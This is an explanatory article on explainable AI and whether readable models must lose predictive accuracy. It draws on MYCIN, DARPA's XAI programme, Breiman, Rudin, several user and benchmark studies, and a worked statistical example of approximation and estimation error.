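# Explainable AI and the performance cost of readable models

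## What does explainable AI set out to do?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of machine-learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to the people who build them, rely on them or are affected by their decisions. Many models in use are black boxes, meaning that people cannot follow how they get from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts consult on bail and parole, is secret. XAI researchers hope to explain black boxes, or replace them with readable models, without giving up much performance. They disagree about how much, if any, they must give up.

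### What a model is and how researchers score it

A model is a procedure that turns an input into a prediction, using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the predictions match past cases with known answers. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a small table of weather and student test results, in which each row is one case. The model predicts the label, which is the test result (poor, good or excellent), from the features, which are temperature, humidity and air pressure. Data in rows and columns, where each column has its own meaning, are called tabular data. Photographs differ from tabular data because a single pixel means very little on its own.

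Some models are easy to read. The same glossary describes an amusement park that charges 2 euros for entry and 0.5 euro for every hour of the stay, so that a model of the total price y after x hours is

y = 2 + 0.5x

With a simple pricing formula, anyone can see what each number does and work out the price by hand. A deep neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units. It may have millions of parameters, and none of them has a meaning like "price per hour" on its own.

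A model with enough parameters can reproduce its training cases without learning any general pattern. Researchers therefore keep some cases out of training and score the model on this test data. For a classification task, where the model picks a category, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. A model that gets 40 of 50 cases right has an accuracy of 80%. Accuracy misleads when one category is rare. In another of the glossary's examples, with a million negative cases and ten positive ones, a model that always predicts "negative" is right more than 99.99% of the time but never finds a positive case.

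AUC, short for area under the ROC curve, is less misleading. It is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. For example, six ill and six healthy patients form 36 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient gets the higher score in 32 of them, the AUC is 32/36, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, as does a model that always answers "negative". A model that scores every positive case above every negative one has an AUC of 1.

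Where the label is a number, such as a price, researchers often use R-squared. It compares the model's squared errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true value for case i, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. A perfect model has an R-squared of 1 and the baseline has 0. On test data, R-squared can fall below 0 when the model does worse than always predicting ȳ.

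### Why early systems could print their reasoning

Explaining a program's conclusions was easier when people wrote its knowledge in by hand. MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, used if-then rules from medical experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, the program concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*.

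*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its reasoning. Its developers built all the rules from a library of 60 building blocks and gave each block an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence. The program also recorded every goal it pursued, the rules it tried for that goal, and the reason for each failure.

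In one consultation, the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the physician typed WHY, the program displayed Rule 037: the organism was already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Typing WHY again displayed the next rule up the chain, which used the family to identify the organism. The command HOW went down the chain, tracing the finding about oxygen to Rule 027 and the stain result to an answer the physician had typed earlier.

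All this worked because the program displayed the actual rules it ran, not an approximation of them. But the printed rules often fell short as explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a companion chapter on the project's history, attributes this to a lack of "support knowledge", the medical reasons why a rule's conclusion follows from its conditions. A medical student who did not know why a hospital infection points to different bacteria would learn little from Rule 037. The chapter also records that the first version of the facility was a debugging aid that displayed rules in the programming language LISP. The group became interested in physicians as readers later. A survey of 200 physicians eventually supported this interest, as they rated good explanations the most important requirement for a clinical advice program.

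DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Department's research agency, opens by describing what changed after that. Hand-written systems proved expensive to build and too brittle for the complexity of the real world. Machine learning succeeded where they had failed, with techniques such as random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) and deep neural networks, which construct models in "their own internal representations". An engineer can trace a neural network's calculation by printing every multiplication and addition, but the intermediate results are numbers without names, and nobody has an English template for describing what each one means.

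### DARPA's programme

DARPA's call gave the field its best-known statement of purpose. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency formulated the programme in 2015. It published the call on 10 August 2016, research began in May 2017, and the programme ended in 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, lists eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation, with the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. The teams worked on picking out events of interest in large collections of images, video and text, and on controlling autonomous vehicles in simulation.

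On its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA asked for techniques that produce more explainable models "while maintaining a high level of learning performance", meaning prediction accuracy. It also wanted users to be able to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage the resulting systems. Appropriate trust means that an intelligence analyst, for example, knows which recommendations to doubt rather than accepting or ignoring them all.

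In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a presentation to prospective bidders the day after the call, Gunning (2016) expressed the user's needs as six questions. Two concern a single decision: why the system did what it did, and why it did not do something else. The other four are about when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands addressed questions about a single decision but helped little with the other four, since a list of the rules behind one diagnosis does not show how often such diagnoses are wrong.

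The two halves of the aim also need different tests. A team can measure accuracy by running a model on test data. Gunning and Aha insist that the quality of an explanation depends on whether it helps people, so assessing it requires experiments with people. Their evaluation plan compared users who worked with full explanations, partial ones, none, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The measures included users' satisfaction, ability to predict what the system would do, and success at the task.

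DARPA's funding call asserts an "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, which the agency illustrated with a chart it labelled notional. DARPA therefore funded a portfolio of methods under three strategies, so that future developers could choose how to balance the two.

Deep explanation modifies or adds to a neural network so that it produces something people can use. One of DARPA's examples builds on programs that caption photographs. The same approach might be used to train a second network to write explanations for the first, so that the label "cat" comes with a mention of fur, whiskers and claws. DARPA acknowledges in its call that this would not require anyone to identify the concepts in the original network. The text could therefore be plausible without describing what the network computed.

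To get an interpretable model, developers choose a different kind of model from the start. DARPA's example is the Bayesian rule list, a short sequence of if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data. A reader goes down the list until a rule applies, and that rule gives the prediction. DARPA's call describes such techniques as inherently more explainable, "even if their performance is less than optimal".

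The remaining strategy, model induction, works on any model. A separate program feeds inputs to the black box, observes the outputs and infers a simpler model that approximates them. The example in the call is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016.

The three strategies draw on two approaches. One is to build an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that people can follow how it computes its output. The other is to produce a post-hoc explanation, which describes an existing model without changing it. Rule lists are interpretable models, and model induction is post-hoc. Deep explanation can involve either approach, because redesigning a network's layers changes the model, while using a second network to describe a finished one does not. The two approaches affect performance differently. Restricting a model's form can make its predictions better or worse, whereas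 a post-hoc method leaves them unchanged but may describe the model incorrectly.

### Rival definitions of the aim

DARPA defined its goal by the effect on a user. Gunning and Aha explain that the agency chose the term "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation. They define an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. This definition does not require the model itself to be simple, so a black box with a good enough interface would qualify.

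Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, starts from the model instead. She says an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what experts know about the domain. A lender might require that the estimated risk of default never falls as the number of missed payments rises. Constraints can also come from physical laws. A common constraint for tabular data is sparsity, which means using few features, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once. Rudin denies that any single definition could cover all domains. She also objects to the word "explanation" for a second model that imitates a black box, and would rather call its output a summary of predictions.

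Her definition is broad, and she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. A model with thousands of decision trees could obey the domain knowledge in the lender's rule about missed payments and still leave a loan officer unable to answer most of DARPA's six questions.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, reviewed about 400 publications and found no agreement on what the central terms mean. They treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one, covering whatever a model does to clarify its workings. They also grade transparent models on three levels:

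- An algorithmically transparent model is open to mathematical analysis, so that a user can understand the process that leads from any input to its output.
- A decomposable model is one in which every input, parameter and calculation also makes sense separately, without further tools.
- A simulatable model is small enough, in addition, for a person to think through as a whole.

Size alone can therefore exclude a model from the top level. A rule system with too many rules is excluded even though each rule is clear, while a neural network with only one unit still qualifies.

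Mechanistic interpretability has a different goal, which is to reverse-engineer trained neural networks, much as a programmer might reconstruct a finished program's source code. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the name. Researchers search a network for internal patterns of activity that correspond to concepts (also called "features", though they are not columns in a table) and for circuits, the chains of these patterns that lead to an output. They test a proposed circuit by strengthening or suppressing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. The work counts as post-hoc explanation because it leaves the trained model as it is, but unlike model induction it examines the model's internal workings. Its usual readers are other researchers, some of whom want to verify how a complex AI system behaves before people depend on it.

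### Who needs the explanation

Much of the disagreement over definitions comes from assuming different audiences. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI as one that, given an audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. They criticise DARPA's definition for naming only understanding and trust, and leaving out purposes such as fairness and the search for causes. DARPA's call had concentrated on the end user who acts on a system's output, but by 2021 the agency was considering a wider audience. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation by Turek, the programme's last manager, separates developers, end users and regulators. Turek does not list the people the system makes decisions about, such as defendants or loan applicants, as a separate group, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey does.

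| Audience | What an explanation is for, after Turek | Goals in the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or data scientist | Exposing finer details in order to modify the system | Confidence that the model is stable; reuse on other problems |
| End user with domain expertise | Aiding decisions and justifying actions | Trustworthiness, causes, reuse, confidence, interaction with the model |
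| Affected person | No separate entry | Trustworthiness, fairness, accessibility, interaction, privacy |
| Regulator | Checking that decisions are defensible and meet requirements | Causes, confidence, fairness, privacy |

One explanation will rarely serve all four. A developer who suspects a faulty column in the data needs detail that would overwhelm a loan applicant, who may only want to know whether the refusal was fair. Whether a model counts as interpretable can also depend on the audience. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues class logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of the features, as transparent but add that a lay audience may need charts or other post-hoc help to understand it.

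By 2019, researchers had served some of these audiences more than others. The survey's table of goals lists nine publications under trustworthiness, the goal closest to DARPA's, and only one under privacy. It lists far more whose goal was to extract information about a model's inner relations, or to understand a model well enough to improve it or use it elsewhere.

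## What exactly is the claim that readability costs performance, and can it be measured?

Long before DARPA drew its chart, statisticians were arguing over the belief that readable models predict worse. The best-known statement of that belief comes from Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley. People have since used the same words for several different claims, and there is still no agreed way to measure how readable a model is.

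### Breiman's dilemma

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) divided statisticians into two groups. By Breiman's estimate, 98% assumed a formula for how nature produces an outcome, such as a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, and then fitted its coefficients. The other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted well on test data. Breiman wanted his colleagues to take the smaller group seriously, but he admitted that its methods had a drawback, which he called the Occam dilemma after the maxim that simpler is better. In prediction, he wrote, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict".

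Breiman's main evidence came from decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-no questions about a case's features, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the prediction. Breiman had helped develop CART, a 1984 algorithm that grows such trees one question at a time. He once used a tree to show a group of Colorado judges what delayed criminal trials in their state. One of its questions was whether the case came from District N, and afterward he heard a judge say he had known the people there were dragging their feet. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow how 100 trees arrive at a vote.

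He compared CART with random forests on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. Five of them show how much the gap varied:

| Data set | Features | Test error, single tree (%) | Test error, forest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Glass | 9 | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1 | 6.2 |

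The readable model scored about one percentage point lower than the less readable one on the diabetes data, and almost eleven points lower on the handwritten digits, where each feature is the brightness of one pixel.

Breiman thought it was a mistake to frame the matter as a choice between accuracy and interpretability. He thought the purpose of a model is to provide reliable information about how the features relate to the outcome, and that an accurate black box can do this if the analyst examines it afterwards. His advice, which people who cite him for the trade-off often leave out, was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

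Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, disagreed in a comment on the essay. Rudin (2025) retells the exchange in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Hoadley had tried many ways of making a readable scorecard more complex, and none improved its results on test data. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 connection weights for the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception. Hoadley's experience with one company's data refutes a universal rule but doesn't show which outcome is typical.

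Rudin, whose research group develops readable models, thinks Hoadley's result is the norm. She suggests that Breiman saw a conflict because he had only two kinds of simple model in mind, linear models and CART trees. A linear model that includes age has to raise or lower the predicted risk by the same amount for every year. That fits reoffending poorly, because one would expect the risk to fall with age and then level off. CART picks questions by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best tree overall, so it may miss a small tree that is accurate. Computers in 1984 could not have done that search, but current algorithms can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Breiman's table therefore shows how much accuracy is lost by using CART, and a better tree might lose less.

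### DARPA's chart and Rudin's objections

DARPA's chart has learning performance on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning scores highest on performance and lowest on explainability, decision trees do the reverse, and other methods, such as random forests, lie between them. In the accompanying text, Gunning and Aha are fairly cautious, writing that there "seems to be" a tension between performance and explainability and that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable.

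Rudin reproduced the chart to attack it. She points out that nobody generated it from data and that neither axis has units. It appears to compare several algorithms on one fixed data set, but it is unclear which algorithms would produce it. She asks whether it would be fair to compare CART, from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate. She also objects to assuming a fixed data set, because in practice analysts look at their results, correct the data and try again, and a readable model makes that easier.

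DARPA labelled the chart notional, so the lack of data does not mean the agency misreported anything, but the chart is not evidence. The objection that it compares old trees with new networks is more serious, because it applies equally to real experiments such as Breiman's.

### Four different claims

It helps to fix what a performance cost would be. For a given task and a given measure of performance,

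performance cost = score of the best available model − score of the best available readable model

If the best available model is readable, requiring readability doesn't reduce performance. People who say that readability reduces performance may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

People who say readability costs performance may mean that the cost is logically necessary, so that a readable model must do worse on every task. The amusement park's price formula refutes this, since no black box can predict the price better than the formula that sets it. Logic guarantees only that the best of all models is at least as good as the best readable one, because readable models are a subset of all models. The two may be equally good. When Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, she is denying that readability necessarily costs performance.

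A more modest claim is that the best models people actually have are usually opaque. Breiman's and DARPA's wording fits this reading best. Whether it is true depends on the date, the kind of task and the effort that went into each kind of model. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but says that on tabular data with meaningful features there is often no significant difference in performance. She adds that belief in the trade-off is partly self-sustaining, because researchers learn deep learning rather than interpretable methods, and many don't attempt a readable model. A black box may then perform best because nobody put serious effort into a readable alternative.

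The claim can also be about a single method, whose performance falls as its user demands more readability. Rudin gives a formula that makes this exact. An algorithm looks for the tree, or other set of logical rules, that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model)

where size might be the number of leaves. The number λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a leaf only when doing so cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Raising λ gives a smaller tree, whose training error is the same or higher, so on training data the trade-off follows from the arithmetic. Test error may behave differently, since a larger tree can pick up accidents of the training data. Nor does a drop within one method reveal how far it is from the best black box. A tree with five leaves may do worse than one with twenty, while the one with twenty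 matches a random forest. Rudin warns that anyone can produce an "artificial" trade-off by removing parts of a good model until it fails.

Lastly, readable models may take more labour or computing to build without being less accurate, a claim Rudin accepts. Somebody who knows the domain has to decide what counts as readable there and construct suitable features. Finding the best small model is also a hard computational problem. CORELS, an algorithm that she and colleagues use to find short lists of if-then rules, would need an extremely long time to check every possible list, even for a fairly small data set. By using mathematical results to rule out most of the candidates in advance, it found the best list for a set of criminal records from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. Many organisations have no analysts trained for this work, so the readable model they build in the time available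 can easily be less accurate than one a specialist would have built.

### What belongs on the readability axis

Three of the four claims concern how performance changes with readability, so testing them requires a way to compare how readable models are. Performance has standard measures, such as accuracy and AUC, but readability has several candidate measures that can rank the same two models differently.

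The three levels of transparency in the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). The survey ranks them, but Lipton treated them as separate ideas that can conflict.

Lipton notes that simulatability could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work involved in a single prediction. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions along every path has 1,024 leaves, which is too many for a person to take in, but following one case through it is easy. Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature, since a large linear model or tree may be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

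An additive model with thousands of terms can still be decomposable, meaning that each part makes sense on its own, even though nobody could simulate the whole model. But a part that seems to make sense may mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

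Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, and for deep networks they had no such guarantee. Later writers use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a benchmark study from January 2026, applies it to models whose calculation from input to output is fully open, which is a property of the finished model. (*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) otherwise follows Lipton's scheme, and describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept.)

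Lipton therefore questions whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can understand, while linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform comparably. In earlier work on medical records, he and two colleagues found that linear models came close to a neural network only with inputs that were hard to interpret. In such cases the linear model is better on algorithmic transparency but worse on decomposability, so it cannot be placed correctly on a chart with a single explainability axis.

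Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers were relying on a sense of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing:

- Application-grounded tests use real people and real tasks. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations, and the researchers would see whether they caught more errors. A good comparison is how much an explanation from another person would have helped.
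- Human-grounded tests use people but simplify the task, so that the researchers need not recruit specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output for a given input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally-grounded tests use no people. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for readability, known as a proxy, such as the number of features a model uses.

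Proxies are easy to measure and give an algorithm something definite to optimise. The size term in Rudin's formula is one such proxy. The 2026 benchmark uses others, limiting the depth of its ordinary decision trees and including methods that search for the smallest trees or the shortest formulas. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a proxy most appropriate after experiments with people have validated it. They ask how one would compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes, which are typical cases that the model compares with each new case. One prototype can contain much more information than one feature. Specialists may also prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they already know.

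Some researchers have tried to support proxies with better evidence. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey in which people answered multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas. The researchers tested simulatability by asking what a formula would output, and decomposability by asking how it would behave as one variable moved through a range of values. They had to design these questions themselves because neither property had a standard measure.

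### A test on people

In 2022, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and two colleagues at New York University ran a human-grounded test of the trade-off, reported in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They used two public data sets. The first covers 1,044 Portuguese school students, and the task was to predict who would fail the final year so that a school could offer tutoring. The second covers 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000 so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The researchers assumed there were resources to tutor only a quarter of the students and inspect only a quarter of the houses.

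They first measured performance by accuracy and by precision in the top quarter, which is the share of correct flags among the cases a model ranks in its top 25%. The best black box on both tasks was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Task and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
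| Houses, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Readable models performed little or no worse in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, a readable model would have sent noticeably more assessors to the wrong houses. The student figures are probably too high for every model, because two of the features included information from the year the models were predicting.

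To measure readability, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education for the student task and 168 from the property business for the house task. Each person saw one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, shown to some participants with SHAP, a post-hoc method that assigns each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, and to others without it. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown as a formula, or a decision tree, shown as a diagram. Everyone also received an overview with the features ranked by importance. They then had to predict the model's output for one student or house and identify the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

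On average, there was no statistically significant difference between how well people did with interpretable models and with black boxes on either task, and participants rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Among individual model types, people were best at anticipating the output of the black box, without SHAP in the student study and with it in the house study. They were worst at naming the most important feature when they had a decision tree, the kind of model Breiman gave an A+. Many chose the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, although the overview had told them otherwise. Bell and colleagues suspect that extra information overloaded people.

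These results are evidence against assuming that a tree or a formula is readable because of its type, but weaker evidence that black boxes are just as readable. People may need little understanding of a model to predict its output on ordinary cases. A teacher who knows nothing about the model can guess that a student with several past failures will probably fail again, and an accurate model will often predict the same. The study did not ask anyone to find a case where the model was wrong. The researchers concede that their question about the most important feature confused some participants, and that nobody had a real student or house at stake. The random forest that people saw was also no more precise on the houses than the decision tree, with both at 0.78. XGBoost, which reached 0.85, was not in the survey.

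### A scale without people

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, used the functionally-grounded approach. They predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays, lockdowns and the opening of temporary bike lanes. They trained the models on half of the data and tested them on the other half. For most types of model, they fitted one version with few parameters, one with many, and one whose settings they tuned on the training data.

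To rank the models by readability, they first ordered the types of model from easiest to hardest to interpret, using a ranking from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey. They then ordered the models within each type by their number of parameters. A higher rank meant that a model was harder to read. They compared these ranks with R², which they calculated as the correlation between predicted and actual counts.

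Among the interpretable models, those that were harder to read tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (1 means two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated). Among the black boxes the correlation was −0.05, so extra complexity brought no general benefit there. With only the tuned models, the correlations were 0.38 for the interpretable models and 0.2 for the black boxes. Among the interpretable models, one rank on the scale went with a difference of only about 0.004 in R².

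This supports the claim that requiring more readability lowers performance, at least among interpretable models, but not the claim that the best models are opaque. Obster and colleagues report that interpretable boosting models, which build a prediction from many small readable terms, often did better than the black boxes, especially when they included interactions (effects of one feature that depend on another).

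The scale is open to dispute. The researchers acknowledge that the order of model types is a matter of expert opinion, and they did not test it on people. Bell and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt such an order. The scale also counts every parameter equally, however much it affects the prediction, and the ranks change whenever someone adds another model. Some of the trend could come from including versions that the researchers deliberately kept small, which is close to what Rudin means by an artificial trade-off. But the correlation remained when they left out the untuned models, so this can't explain all of it.

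### What depends on the answer

If readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes, regulators could ask for them. Rudin proposes a possible rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The burden would fall on the organisation that wants to use or sell the black box. She thinks the rule could stop companies from selling secret models that predict reoffending. On the Broward County data, a three-rule list that CORELS produced using age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. She also warns that if governments applied the rule too broadly, companies might withdraw from areas where machine learning could do good.

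Applying such a rule would require decisions on unsettled questions, including how to measure performance and which models count as interpretable. On Bell and colleagues' house data, a regulator who looked at accuracy would probably forbid the black box, while one who looked at precision in the top quarter would probably allow it. It is also hard to prove that no equally good readable model exists, because a failed search may only mean that the searchers lacked skill or time. An algorithm like CORELS can certify that no rule list scores better on its formula for a given set of training data, but this doesn't cover other kinds of readable model. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids the need for proof by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Others could then judge whether the difference was worth it.

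In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that careful testing of a model's accuracy for a specific use can matter more than an explanation of its output. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for decades before anyone knew how they worked, relying on evidence that the treatments helped. London thinks medicine should treat predictive models in a similar way. Lipton had earlier warned that building transparent models to win doctors' trust may set back the longer-term aim of better health care. He argued that before giving up predictive power, developers should check that they are not just giving in to an institution's bias against new methods.

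Rudin's rule allows a black box that is really more accurate than any readable model, and London's argument gives no reason to choose one that isn't. Rudin and London differ mainly on how far to trust a measured advantage in accuracy. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some of the images and identified the type of machine. Such a model can score well on test data from the same hospitals and then fail where the equipment is different. London would test it under the conditions in which doctors will use it. Rudin would first want people to be able to see what the model relies on, since testers can only check the conditions they have thought of.

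## When must a readable model lose accuracy?

### The constraint argument

The theoretical case for a performance cost rests on the point that readable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them can at most equal the best overall. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, built a formal analysis on this. They avoided defining interpretability and assumed only that someone can sort the models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones without looking at the training data. If H is the class of all models under consideration and H_I contains the interpretable ones, then

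lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes the restriction to readable models as a loss of expressivity, the range of functions that a class of models can reproduce. It often advises physicists to choose the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough.

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), however, a trade-off arises only when none of the accurate models is interpretable. The inequality also compares a class of models with part of that same class, which is not what people do when they compare two methods. A random forest predicts in steps, so it cannot exactly reproduce a straight-line formula like the amusement park's price. The formula is therefore outside the forest's class and could be more accurate without contradicting the constraint argument.

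In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero (2026) concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, because a model can meet his conditions for interpretability and remain fully expressive. This is possible only if the conditions do not limit which functions a model can represent. A limit on size does restrict them, since a tree with ten leaves, for example, can give at most ten different predictions.

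### Approximation error and estimation error

The inequality concerns the best model in each class, but developers have a limited sample of cases and rarely find that model. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy therefore split the error of a trained model into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve, and it would remain even with unlimited data. Estimation error is the additional error that arises because training on a limited sample produces a worse model than the best in the class. Requiring readability shrinks the class, which can never reduce approximation error but often reduces estimation error, because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample.

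The outcome depends on which change is larger, which depends on the amount of data relative to the flexibility of H. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in a class can label in every possible way. For straight cuts across a plane, it is 3. If there are far more training cases than the VC dimension of H, estimation error is small for both classes, so the restriction brings no benefit and any increase in approximation error lowers accuracy. With fewer cases, the restriction may reduce estimation error by more than it increases approximation error, in which case the readable model predicts better. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that studies reporting a trade-off do not contradict those reporting none.

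Their analysis leaves out some of what happens in practice. It assumes that a model is either interpretable or not, and that everyone agrees which. It also doesn't cover an analyst who decides what is readable after seeing the training data.

### A worked example

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + a·x₁·x₂ + noise

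where the noise has an average of 0 and a variance of s. The third term is an interaction. Raising x₁ from −1 to +1 adds 2 + 2a to the outcome when x₂ is +1, but only 2 − 2a when x₂ is −1. An additive model, which sums one separate curve per feature, has to add the same amount in both cases. With a = 0.5, the best it can do is this:

| x₁ | x₂ | Average outcome | Best additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
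| +1 | +1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |

Every prediction is off by 0.5, and changing a curve to improve one row makes another row worse. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove the general result in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. When features are independent, the best additive approximation of a function keeps its single-feature parts and drops the rest. A product of two such features that both average zero has no single-feature part, so the approximation captures none of it.

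The variance of y is 1 + 1 + a² + s, of which the additive model misses a². Its loss of R-squared is therefore

a² / (2 + a² + s)

With a = 0.5 and no noise, the loss is 0.25/2.25, or 0.111. With a noise variance of 2, it is 0.25/4.25, or 0.059. The additive model's extra squared error is 0.25 in both cases, but the loss looks smaller with noise because noise adds variance that no model can explain.

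If the developer allows one term for x₁ and x₂ together, the loss of accuracy disappears. That term is a table with four entries that anyone can read. The ban on interactions caused the loss, and a model can be readable without that ban.

The loss also shrinks when the features are related. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, their product is usually +1, and the model's constant term can capture most of the product's effect. The loss without noise then falls from 0.111 to 0.024. On 13 real data sets, Selbæk and Hammer found that additive summaries of black boxes often exceeded the limit that applies to independent features.

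The same example can show the effect of limited data. Suppose the training cases are spread evenly over the four combinations and ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients. Each coefficient then adds s/n to the expected squared error, where n is the number of training cases. The additive model has three coefficients (including the constant) and the model with the pair term has four. With a = 0.5 and s = 2, their expected squared errors beyond the unavoidable noise are:

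| Training cases | Additive model | Model with pair term |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 + 1.50 = 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.25 + 0.015 = 0.265 | 0.02 |

The 0.25 is approximation error and the rest is estimation error. With fewer than eight cases, the additive model predicts better even though it has the wrong form. Real tables have more columns, which raises this threshold. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and estimating a coefficient for each pair from 1,000 cases would add about 0.38 to the squared error, more than the additive model adds by ignoring the one pair that matters. A model with only the right pair would be best, if the developer can find that pair among the 190.

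### When a small tree is enough

The example restricted the model's form, but trees are usually restricted in size. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) asked when a tree of limited depth can imitate a given yes-or-no classifier. They proved that if the tree's questions come from a simple class (one with a finite VC dimension), there are only three possibilities. Trees may be unable to match the classifier to arbitrary accuracy. They may be able to match it, but no limit on the depth they need holds for all data. Or one fixed depth may be enough for any accuracy and any distribution of the data.

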